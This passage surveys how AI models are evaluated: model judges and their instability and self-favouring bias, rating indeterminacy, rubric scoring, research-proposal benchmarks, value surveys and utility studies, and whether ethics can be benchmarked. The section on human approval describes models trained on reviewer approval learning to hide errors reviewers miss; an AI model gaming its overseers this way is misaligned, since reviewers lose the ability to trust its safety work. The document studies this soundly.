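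The platform can also run a rule check on every answer and send only those marked wrong to a judge. Suppose a model answers 1,000 mathematics questions and the rule check accepts 700 answers, all of them correct. Of the other 300, 50 are correct but written in an unexpected form, and 250 are wrong. If the judge accepts 45 of the 50 and mistakenly accepts 10 of the 250, the final score is 75.5%, close to the true 75%, and the judge has to evaluate only 300 answers.

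In the chain, the judge marks only the answers that the rule check rejected, so it can correct errors that make a score too low but not those that make it too high. In a parallel mode, the rule check and the judge both mark every answer, and an answer counts as correct if either accepts it. This mode requires more judge calls but should produce the same final verdicts as the chain if the judge is consistent.

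### Is a model judge objective?

A tester can keep an AI judge's model version, prompt and settings fixed, which makes its scoring much easier to repeat than scoring by a panel of people. But the model still has to judge whether a reply is tactful, using what it learned from text that people wrote and, usually, from people's ratings of earlier replies. The scoring is therefore still subjective, with a model's judgement replacing a person's.

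The boundary between objective and subjective methods is not very sharp. PESQ, the telephone engineers' program, counts as objective even though it also predicts people's opinions. Engineers specified how PESQ compares two recordings, but nobody specified how a language model should weigh tact against brevity. When the model is checking an answer against a reference answer of "1/2", it has so little to weigh that it hardly matters whether we call the method objective or subjective.

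### Unstable and biased verdicts

AI judges often give the same text different scores on repeated runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found low consistency between runs and described the ratings as "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct a judge that always scores too high.

An AI judge's leniency can depend on its prompt. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on research proposals with experts' verdicts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B correctly identified all of the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the weak ones, so it approved nearly everything. With an "aggressive" prompt, it identified 55.6% of the weak proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. Either prompt could be used in a fixed procedure, but whoever chooses the prompt decides how strict the judge will be.

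The order of the options also affects a model's judgments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research and estimate the probability that experts preferred each one. Swapping the order of the proposals moved these probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A judge that gives a proposal 60% when it comes first and 40% when it comes second is choosing whichever it reads first. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, which removes the bias but leaves no information about quality. The models whose probabilities moved most also tended to be less accurate, even after averaging.

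AI judges can also favour their own work. In Epoch AI's November 2026 tests, models preferred their own output to better work by people. A developer who uses the same model to write and judge replies may therefore overestimate their quality. Hiding the authors' names, which protects against bias in human raters, may not be enough, because a model may recognise its own style or simply favour it.

### When more than one rating is defensible

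Before relying on an AI judge, testers usually collect several human ratings of each item, treat the most common one as correct and count how often the judge matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can lead testers to choose the wrong judge.

Rating indeterminacy occurs when a single rater could defend more than one answer. For example, a rater might consider "Nice work, genius" toxic if the speaker is being sarcastic, but not otherwise. Missing context or a vague definition of toxicity can cause this. Raters normally have to choose one answer, so the data doesn't record their doubt.

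Suppose 100 people rate two remarks, and those who find both answers reasonable are equally likely to choose either:

| | "Nice work, genius" | "Only a fool would vote for that" |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 30 | 45 |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 40 | 55 |
| Both are reasonable | 30 | 0 |
| Forced to choose: toxic / not toxic | 45 / 55 | 45 / 55 |
| Total who find "toxic" reasonable | 60 | 45 |

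A cautious website might remove any remark that at least half of the raters could reasonably call toxic. It should then remove "Nice work, genius" and keep the other remark, but the forced choices are identical for both, so the website could not use them to tell the remarks apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally, under their model of how raters choose, that unless the instructions say what to do when several answers fit, testers cannot work out from forced choices which answers raters found reasonable.

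Suppose two models judge "Nice work, genius". Model A rates both answers as reasonable and outputs "toxic" when it must choose one. Model B rates only "not toxic" as reasonable. The majority label is "not toxic", so B is right and A is wrong under the usual comparison. But most of the raters also considered "toxic" a reasonable answer, and a website that used B would leave up a remark that its policy requires it to remove.

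The researchers tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, fluency and factual consistency. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the researchers compared forced choices. But Claude's decisions about which comments to remove were 30% less consistent with people's decisions than Mistral Small's were.

The researchers had only people's forced choices, so the 30% depends on an assumption about how likely a rater who chose one answer was to find the other reasonable too. They tried a range of values based on measurements of the models. If that probability was below about 0.2 or 0.3, the best standard statistical comparison did nearly as well as their own method, though simply counting matches did not. Real raters may have fewer doubts than this range allows for. But the models clearly resolve doubt in different ways. On fluency,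 the same probability ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across three of them.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding a "maybe" option and telling raters exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, testers can ask raters to mark every answer they find reasonable. For existing datasets of forced choices, collecting both a forced choice and all reasonable answers for as few as 100 items recovered most of the benefit. These methods let the judge's users decide how to handle doubtful cases. A children's website might remove them, while a forum for political debate might keep them.

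### Scoring with a rubric

A vague question such as "Is this good advice?" is likely to have many defensible answers. A rubric replaces it with a list of narrower questions, each marked separately. HealthBench (2025), for example, scores models' answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote. MoReBench (2025) does the same for moral reasoning. It has 1,000 moral dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. The experts listed what good reasoning about each dilemma should include or avoid, rather than deciding which choice is right. The criteria cover noticing what is at stake, logic, clarity, practical help and avoiding harm.

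Each criterion has a nonzero weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A response scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one. The equation in *MoReBench* codes criteria as 1 or −1, which doesn't produce this range. Scores do range from 0 to 100 if they are calculated as the percentage of the total absolute weight that comes from positive criteria met and negative criteria avoided.

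One of the dilemmas is whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked as a kindness. An invented rubric with four criteria shows how the scoring works:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the friend's effort | +3 | Yes | No |
| Considers honesty towards the friend | +2 | No | Yes |
| Suggests something specific to say | +2 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a lie | −2 | Yes | No |

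The weights, ignoring their signs, add up to 9. Reply A gets 3 + 2 = 5 points, or 56%. Reply B gets 2 + 2 points for the positive criteria it meets and 2 for not recommending a lie, for a total of 6, or 67%. If the expert had considered honesty less important and weighted the two honesty criteria +1 and −1, the total would be 7 and A would win by 71% to 57%, even though the replies and every yes and no in the table would be the same.

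Deciding whether a reply recommends a lie takes little judgement. Most of the moral judgement went into choosing the criteria and their weights before any model answered. Other people can therefore read the rubric and object to it, and the same rubric applies to every model. But the scores also reflect the views of the people who wrote it. About 55% of the experts were from the United States and 74% were men. A second expert reviewed each rubric and could change it, which should catch omissions but may not catch assumptions that both experts share.

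Two experts independently marked whether the same responses met the criteria, and they agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.75. If they marked about half of the criteria as met, they agreed on roughly 87% of all the criteria. This measures agreement about applying a rubric, not about what should be in it. Two philosophers could agree on every yes and no in the table about the meal and still disagree about how bad a lie is.

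To choose a model judge, the researchers compared 7,176 model verdicts with one expert's. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 100 for a perfect match. They calculated it separately for different kinds of response and took each judge's lowest score. GPT-5 scored 77.5 at a cost of $156, and the open model GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3 for $1.91, so they used GPT-oss-120b. Neither model seems to match the experts as well as the experts matched each other, even though each question was narrow. Some criteria still require judgement, such as whether a response explains how competing considerations affect each other.

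The researchers also tested whether the rubrics favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote a good argument for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group wrote an equally good argument for the opposite one. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which did not differ significantly. This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it seems, because the conclusions were assigned at random. A rubric that strongly favoured one side would have helped each group about half the time, so the averages would have been similar anyway. Comparing the scores for the two sides within each dilemma would be a better test.

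Length is another problem, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* notes that wordier models tend to score higher on HealthBench too. Its own harder version multiplies a model's score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of the model's responses in characters. A model that scores 60 with an average of 2,000 characters drops to 30, while one that scores 40 with 1,000 stays at 40. Among the five model families tested, the largest model came first in four with this correction and in none without it. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about how much brevity should count.

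### Judging research proposals

Rubrics work best when experts know what a good answer contains. In safety research, experts often disagree about which projects are worth doing, and it may take years for results to show who was right. Baig and colleagues therefore labeled TASTE using the preferences of ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience.

Claude Opus 4.6 generated 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about safety problems. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, other researchers agreed with a given preference 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Afterwards, agreement was 49% overall, but 68% among preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence.

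Some of the disagreement came from mistakes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. But in 23% the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models, and in 21% they disagreed about how to weigh importance, feasibility and novelty. A clearer rubric might help researchers agree on how to weigh novelty, but it wouldn't show whether an untested technique will work.

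The final benchmark has 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%. For most pairs from different questions, nobody outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so this estimate compares scores from different people. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full. Both figures are for pairs chosen because they were clear, and researchers would agree much less about an ordinary pair.

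The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so this is only narrowly better than guessing. Fable 5 matched the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals were written for different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs, it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs written for the same question.

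A likely reason is that the models paid too much attention to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to, and too little to how promising the project was. Relevance to the question was the main consideration in 42% of their explanations for pairs written for the same question, compared with 5% for other pairs. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs rose by 17 points, or about three pairs.

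Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents. The lowest score was about 41%. A score somewhat below 50% could be bad luck on so few pairs, or the model could consistently favor something that the researchers dislike. The proposals may also be unusually hard for models to tell apart, because Opus 4.6 had already filtered out the ones it rated as weak.

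It is also unclear how reliable the researchers' preferences are. They had about six minutes for each proposal, plus four for discussion. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that this was too little time for a considered opinion, and that the models should have been able to search the web. Even a model that matched the labels perfectly would have shown only that it could predict these researchers' preferences, not that it could pick successful projects. *TastyBench* tries to avoid relying on opinions by having models predict how quickly papers gain citations. These predictions can be checked against exact answers, but *TastyBench* suggests that citations may be a flawed proxy for good research. That seems right, since papers also gain citations by being fashionable.

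### When human approval is a poor guide

Three months before TASTE appeared, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that human verdicts on some safety research may be wrong in predictable ways. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, where people can verify success, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack clear criteria. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks reliably. For example, they recognise a picture of a bus even though they can't easily define what makes it one. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a powerful model is safe.

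If a developer trains a model by rewarding work that reviewers approve, the model learns to avoid the errors they notice but not the ones they miss. Its work becomes more convincing, and any remaining errors are mostly ones the reviewers can't see. A model judge trained on the same reviewers' verdicts would probably miss those errors too, and its high agreement with people would then be misleading.

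A unanimous verdict from a panel of model judges trained on similar data may be little more reliable than one judge's verdict. More evidence helps less than it seems to if it all has the same weakness. If ten papers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a model is safe, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is 10%.

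One possible remedy is to break a task into smaller questions, as a rubric does. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to help if the smaller questions are easier to judge correctly, but some will still need judgement, and someone has to combine the answers without counting the same evidence twice. They make this case without an experiment, so it doesn't establish how often reviewers miss serious errors. They suggest measuring this on questions that experts can answer but other people can't, and on completed research too recent for a model to have seen in training. Testers could then compare a judge's verdicts with known results instead of other people's opinions.

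## Reading a model's values from its answers and actions

Researchers who want to know a model's values often give it questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. In the World Values Survey, for example, people in many countries rate how important God is in their lives and how justifiable they think abortion is. Researchers give the model the same questions and scales, tell it to reply only with a number, and use a script to compare its answers with national averages.

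This marking is objective, but interpreting the result is not. Social scientists care about a person's answer because it usually reflects an attitude the person already had, will probably still have next month, and may act on. A model's answer of 5 on abortion is a response to one prompt. The script doesn't test whether the model would give the same answer to a slightly different prompt, or whether the answer has anything to do with how the model treats users.

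In 2024, Röttger and colleagues gave language models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of political statements. The models gave substantially different answers when they had to pick a listed option than when they could write freely. People mostly use chatbots in free text, so the forced answers may be a poor guide to what users see.

### Changing only the format

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested three assumptions behind surveys of models' cultural values: stability, extrapolability and steerability. Stability means that a model's answers don't depend on how the survey presents the questions. Extrapolability means that if a model agrees with a culture on a few issues, it will agree with that culture on others. Steerability means that a prompt can make a model answer as people from a particular culture would. The models tested were GPT-4o,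 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large.

To test how stable a model's answers are, the researchers used 180 opinion questions with four-point scales and answers from people in 15 countries. They reversed the order of the options, and separately changed whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text. They converted all answers to a scale from 0 to 1, so adjacent options were 0.33 apart. The format changes often had a larger effect than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114. Whether a researcher lists "very important" first or last could therefore change which country a model appears to resemble.

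Khan and colleagues also had models rate job applicants' cover letters, rewritten to sound, for example, more individualist or more collectivist. The ratings changed when the models had to give reasons first, and when the prompt called the model a career coach instead of a hiring manager. These changes are weaker evidence of instability than a change caused by reversing a list of options, which shouldn't affect the answer. Giving reasons might improve a judgement, and a coach might reasonably look for different things than a hiring manager.

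To test extrapolability, the researchers had the models answer a survey as if they came from 65 different countries, then grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions. They then regrouped them using fewer dimensions. With only one or two, the new groups matched the original ones little better than chance. The same was true of real people's answers, so drawing broad conclusions from a few questions is unreliable for people as well as models.

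Steering also worked badly. When models answered on behalf of particular countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from each other. A prompt that software optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.94. The human figures are probably national averages. If so, part of the gap is unavoidable, because a model has to pick a whole option, and a real citizen who did so would also be some distance from the average.

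### Comparing noise with signal

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, propose a way to check whether a model's answer to a particular question is stable enough to interpret. Their noise-to-signal ratio is:

(seed variation + prompt variation) / variation between models

Each term is a standard deviation. Seed variation is how much a model's answers vary when testers repeat the same prompt, and prompt variation is how much they vary when testers reword it. The denominator is the spread of the models' average answers. If the ratio is above 1, the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models.

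Suppose four models rate the justifiability of abortion from 1 to 10, and their averages are 6, 6, 8 and 8. The standard deviation of these averages is 1. If one model's answers vary by 0.3 between repeats and 0.9 between wordings, its ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1 = 1.2, so it fails. If the researchers then add a fifth model that averages 2, the standard deviation rises to 2.19. The same model's ratio falls to 0.55, so it passes even though its answers haven't changed.

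The denominator therefore depends on which models the researchers include. For claims about culture, the spread between countries, which Khan and colleagues used, would be a more natural comparison. Nguyen and Ahmad also added the two kinds of noise together to get an upper bound, so their count of failures is on the high side. Independent sources of variation are normally combined by adding their squares and taking the square root. In the four-model example, that would give √(0.3² + 0.9²) = 0.95, which is a pass instead of a fail.

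They gave ten survey questions to 12 models, with ten repeats of one prompt and 30 wordings in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Three of the 120 combinations of model and question had no ratio because the model refused to answer. Of the other 117, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1, including 14 above 2. The median was 0.87 and the maximum 5.56.

The ten answers also give each model a position on the Inglehart-Welzel map, which places countries along two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and the other from traditional to secular values. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B the most, by 2.41 map units. That is about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the neutral tone, and comparable to distances between countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved the least, by at most 0.11 units.

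The 42% isn't a good estimate for current models, because nine of the 12 models are small, with at most eight billion parameters, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are old. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest, had a ratio above 1 on only one question, though its seed variation counts as zero because the researchers could not set its random seed. Size alone doesn't seem to guarantee stability, since GPT-4o failed on six questions and GPT-4o-mini on two.

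A question can also have a low median ratio even when a particular model's answers are unstable. The question about homosexuality had one of the lowest median ratios, partly because several models always gave the maximum score. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer different from its first in 25 of the 29 other wordings. The standard deviation of its answers was 1.23 on the ten-point scale, so most of the changes were probably small.

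The refusals are systematic, falling on some of the questions that best separate cultures and that developers are most likely to train models to avoid. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions about homosexuality and abortion under every wording, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, refused the one about national pride. Rewording a question to get an answer can add noise. When the researchers asked about "the role of God" to get around a refusal, that question became the noisiest of the ten. Its median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95 when they restored the survey's own wording.

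Even so, every model that answered enough questions to be placed on the map landed in its self-expressive half, as GPT models had in earlier research. But all the prompts were in English and told the model that it was a human being, so the answers may show how models portray a typical person rather than which values guide them as assistants. Nguyen and Ahmad describe their ratio as a check of reliability, which can't settle this question of validity.

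### Do models have coherent preferences?

Instead of asking for ratings, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They used 500 outcomes and 23 models, and the model had to reply with only "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues repeated each comparison 20 times, ten in each order, to estimate how often the model chose each outcome. They then looked for utilities, numbers for how much the model values each outcome, that would explain the choices:

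P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or 84%.

If a model's choices were arbitrary, no set of utilities would predict them well. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the choices that the researchers had held back, compared with 50.3% for a simulated random chooser. The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples contained a preference cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

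Some of the values looked alarming. The researchers report that GPT-4o's exchange rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. They fitted a curve for each country in which the utility of saving *N* lives is *a* ln *N* + *b*. If *a* were 1 for both countries, and *b* were 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States, saving one Japanese life would have a utility of 2.3. Saving ten American lives would have about the same utility, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

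Khan and colleagues suspected that this result depended on forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives from the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

Mazeika and colleagues make two arguments that bear on this objection. The first is that a forced choice can still reveal indifference. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it always picked option A, whichever outcome that was. When the amount was $10,000 or $1,000, it picked the same outcome in either order. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which made the utilities fit better in many models. The second argument is that a model may deny valuing some lives above others when asked directly, even though its choices follow a pattern.

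"No preference" could therefore be an honest report or a trained answer to a sensitive question, and the rerun doesn't show which. The forced choices are ambiguous too, because a model with no real preference may still break ties consistently. A better test would offer unequal numbers of lives and a neutral option, because tie-breaking could not then explain a choice of one Japanese life over five American lives. The exchange rates are harder to dismiss than a simple ranking of countries because they rest on comparisons of different quantities, but the original prompts had no neutral option.

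Other models also often choose neutral options. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 models answered "equal preference" or "depends" to 48.2% to 100% of questions about their stated preferences when those options were available. The two answers mean different things. A model that answers "depends" isn't necessarily indifferent, since that may be the most sensible reply to a moral question that leaves out important facts.

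Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, examined coherence without adding a neutral option. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. If the outcome were a museum opening, the versions might range from a neglected collection to a world-famous one. GPT-5.5 checked that the order of the versions was clear. The model being tested then chose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A set of seven versions passed against an alternative only if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

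| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest did worse than the mid-sized one. The test is strict, since a single changed answer out of 20 can cause a failure, but a model that rejected all seven versions every time would still pass.

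These results are compatible with the 92% for GPT-4o. The 500 outcomes range from receiving a coffee mug to an asteroid devastating the earth, so a rough ranking is enough to predict most choices. Ajayi and colleagues compared near neighbours, where small errors matter. This difference in range may also explain why Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed across seven languages and several wordings, while Khan and colleagues found large format effects on survey questions. A model can reliably rank curing a sick child above receiving a kayak, yet switch between "agree" and "strongly agree" on a political statement when the format changes.

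### From choices to conduct

A model's choices might be perfectly coherent and still have no effect on anything else it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice procedure with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices on average. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translate texts from Chinese. They told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low.

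A panel of model judges compared 8,400 pairs of work without information about which outcome was at stake. Excluding ties, work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). An explicit appeal to make an effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, which shows that the test could detect differences in quality. Work for an obviously harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated cause, even after the researchers removed refusals.

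Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a model's coherent choices are not evidence that the outcomes it prefers motivate it. That seems right about the quality of the model's writing. But a conscientious human translator wouldn't translate worse for a charity they liked less, so the experiment doesn't show that the preferences are empty. The model may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. Zhou and Ackerman describe related research by Slama and colleagues (2026), in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Preferences may matter more when the task is itself a choice between outcomes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

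Other researchers compare the values a model states with those it acts on. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that models often endorse a position and then act inconsistently with it. In similar studies by Shen and colleagues and by Gu and colleagues, the "action" is a choice in a described scenario. Such a choice is closer to conduct than an answer to an abstract question about honesty, but the model still only writes what it would do, and it may behave differently if it recognises a test.

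In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) look at ordinary written replies. They used a model to turn controversial sections of Wikipedia into 114,745 pairs of prompts that take opposite sides. For example, one prompt asks the tested model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers overall, and its partner asks why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. A model judge rates how far the two replies agree on a scale from −2 to 2, and the average becomes a score from 0 to 100. A pair counts as fully consistent if the tested model refuses both prompts, and scores 50 if it refuses only one.

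Gupta and colleagues call this evaluation objective because the judge looks only for agreement between two essays and doesn't decide which values are desirable. The scoring is still subjective, since the judge has to interpret the essays. On pairs written to be consistent, the judge gave an average score of 81.5, while people who marked a sample of them gave 99.

Claude 3.5 Haiku scored highest, at 68.8. It refused both prompts in 15% of pairs and one prompt in another 30%, and these pairs contributed about 30 of those points. Refusals don't explain its lead, because its average on the remaining pairs works out to about 71, while the chat version of GPT-5, which hardly ever refused, scored 19.5. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3 with far fewer refusals than Haiku, though it often replied that it lacked information.

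A low score on *VAL-Bench* doesn't necessarily mean that a model has confused values. The prompts ask for an argument for one side, and a debating coach can write a good speech for each side without believing both. The phrase "you believe" does mean that a model that complies with both prompts claims two opposite opinions, but many users who write such a prompt probably just want the argument. The benchmark therefore partly measures whether a model holds a position and partly whether it is willing to argue for one it doesn't hold.

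### Stable values and good values

A model that defended sweatshops in reply to both prompts would get full marks. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score highly while favouring values that many people consider undesirable. Coherent utilities have the same limitation. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the choices of a simulated panel of American citizens, which raised its agreement with the panel's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. They could presumably have used the same training to match the model to a panel with bigoted views.

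Consistency is thus evidence that a model's values are stable, but not that they are good. Ajayi and colleagues argue that trusting an agent requires that its values be reasonable, and that they be coherent enough for its behaviour in one situation to help predict its behaviour in another. If a model gave admirable answers to 100 questions but changed them with the order of the options, those answers would give little reason to expect a good answer to the next question. Consistency would also make a model with bad values easier to identify.

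Consistency can also be a fault. Suppose a model must choose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Its choice should not change if the tester changes the patients' names, but perhaps it should if one patient becomes much less likely to survive the operation. A model that always chose the first patient on the list would make the same choice in both cases.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, proposes a way to separate such cases. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, several of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, and competence is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model that had memorised good answers to famous dilemmas would perform well on them without being competent, and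 might fail on a new one.

Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial tests, designed to expose a model that only appears competent, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence of competence. Varying the details of the kidney case could serve both purposes. A model whose choice depended only on the names would fail the adversarial test, while sensible responses to a series of medical facts would be evidence of competence. According to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the co-authors works, the paper presents competence as probably the best evidence that a model will behave well at scale. That is plausible, but the paper is a research plan and doesn't demonstrate it.

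Scoring a model's explanation, as MoReBench does, is not enough to establish competence, because the model may write a good justification for a choice it made on other grounds. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations may not properly assess the moral reasoning that real situations need. *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from MINT, a research group that studies AI and ethics, finds that different benchmarks define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about the same ability.

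To test competence by varying the details, someone must decide which details should matter. Few people would defend choosing a patient based on their name, but thoughtful people disagree about whether a 30-year-old should have priority over a 60-year-old. Haas and colleagues count this kind of moral pluralism among the main difficulties for models used worldwide.

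## Is there a standard that alignment could be measured against?

A tester who grades a model's choice between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old patient needs a correct answer to compare it with. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that testers could ever have such a standard for human values. Some of them argue that moral truth is in dispute, and others that human goals are too complex to write down, that people want conflicting things, or that behaviour is an ambiguous guide to what anyone wants.

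### Moral truth and moral opinion

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. Their main argument has four premises:

1. A benchmark compares a system's outputs with a ground truth.
2. In a benchmark of ethics, the ground truth would have to consist of moral facts that researchers can discover.
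3. Philosophers dispute whether there are any moral facts.
4. The data that researchers use instead, such as answers to moral dilemmas and surveys of opinion, don't supply moral facts.

Moral realists believe that "murder is wrong" states a fact that holds whatever anyone thinks about it. Emotivists believe that the sentence expresses an attitude, as an exclamation does, and is neither true nor false. Error theorists believe that people who say it are trying to state a fact but fail, because there are no moral facts.

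LaCroix and Luccioni don't take sides in this dispute, which weakens their conclusion. If realism might be true, their premises imply only that researchers haven't established that there is anything to measure, not that measuring it is impossible. They also argue, independently of realism, that no dataset can cover the world's endless rare situations. This limits what a good score proves, especially when mistakes can kill, but testers can still have a standard, just as driving examiners do without testing learners on every road.

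LaCroix and Luccioni conclude that moral dilemmas have no right answer "by design", because philosophers compare them to find out which considerations matter. In one version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the bystander can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Most people say they would divert the trolley but not push. Some utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, would do both, while a follower of Kant would at least refuse to push, because that treats a person as a mere means. A utilitarian would disagree that dilemmas have no right answer, since utilitarianism gives an answer to both cases. But a tester who puts those answers in the key has taken the utilitarian's side, and a high score would show only that the model's answers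 match utilitarianism.

Researchers could instead base the answer key on popular opinion. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected opinions through a website that asked visitors which of two groups a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. The choices tested nine factors, including the number of people, their age and whether they were crossing legally. More than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million choices. They most strongly favoured sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, which means they chose the young about three times in four.

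Suppose a carmaker scored its software by how often it agreed with these choices. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed a ban on distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. A car that obeyed this rule would lose marks regardless of whether the commission or the website's visitors were right. Visitors from countries with more economic inequality also treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally. A score based on national opinion would therefore reward a car for favouring executives over homeless people more strongly in those countries, though few people would infer from the visitors' choices that it ought to.

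Awad and colleagues set out to measure what the public expects, and they write that its preferences need not be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". Their participants were also self-selected, so the results may not represent whole populations. The objection therefore applies to using the data as a standard of right and wrong, not to the experiment itself.

### Cases that almost nobody disputes

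One reply is to leave the dilemmas out. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) does this in ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about justice, virtue, duty, well-being and everyday morality. Crowd workers wrote most of the examples, other workers relabelled them, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The researchers also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Longer examples came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether someone was in the wrong, and a post was kept only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of the voters agreed. *JETHICS* (2025) describes a Japanese dataset that also excludes examples on which raters were split.

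Agreement among voters doesn't prove that they are right, but a useful standard may not need moral facts. A realist, an emotivist and an error theorist can disagree about whether anything makes it wrong to take cash from a lost wallet and still all want a household robot not to do it.

ETHICS mostly tests easy cases, so a model could get every one right and still handle a hard question like assisted dying badly. Agreement also depends on whom the researchers ask. The labels came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and annotators in India matched 93.9% of the labels for everyday morality. Carelessness probably explains some of the other 6.1%, but Hendrycks and colleagues take the gap as a sign of some cultural disagreement.

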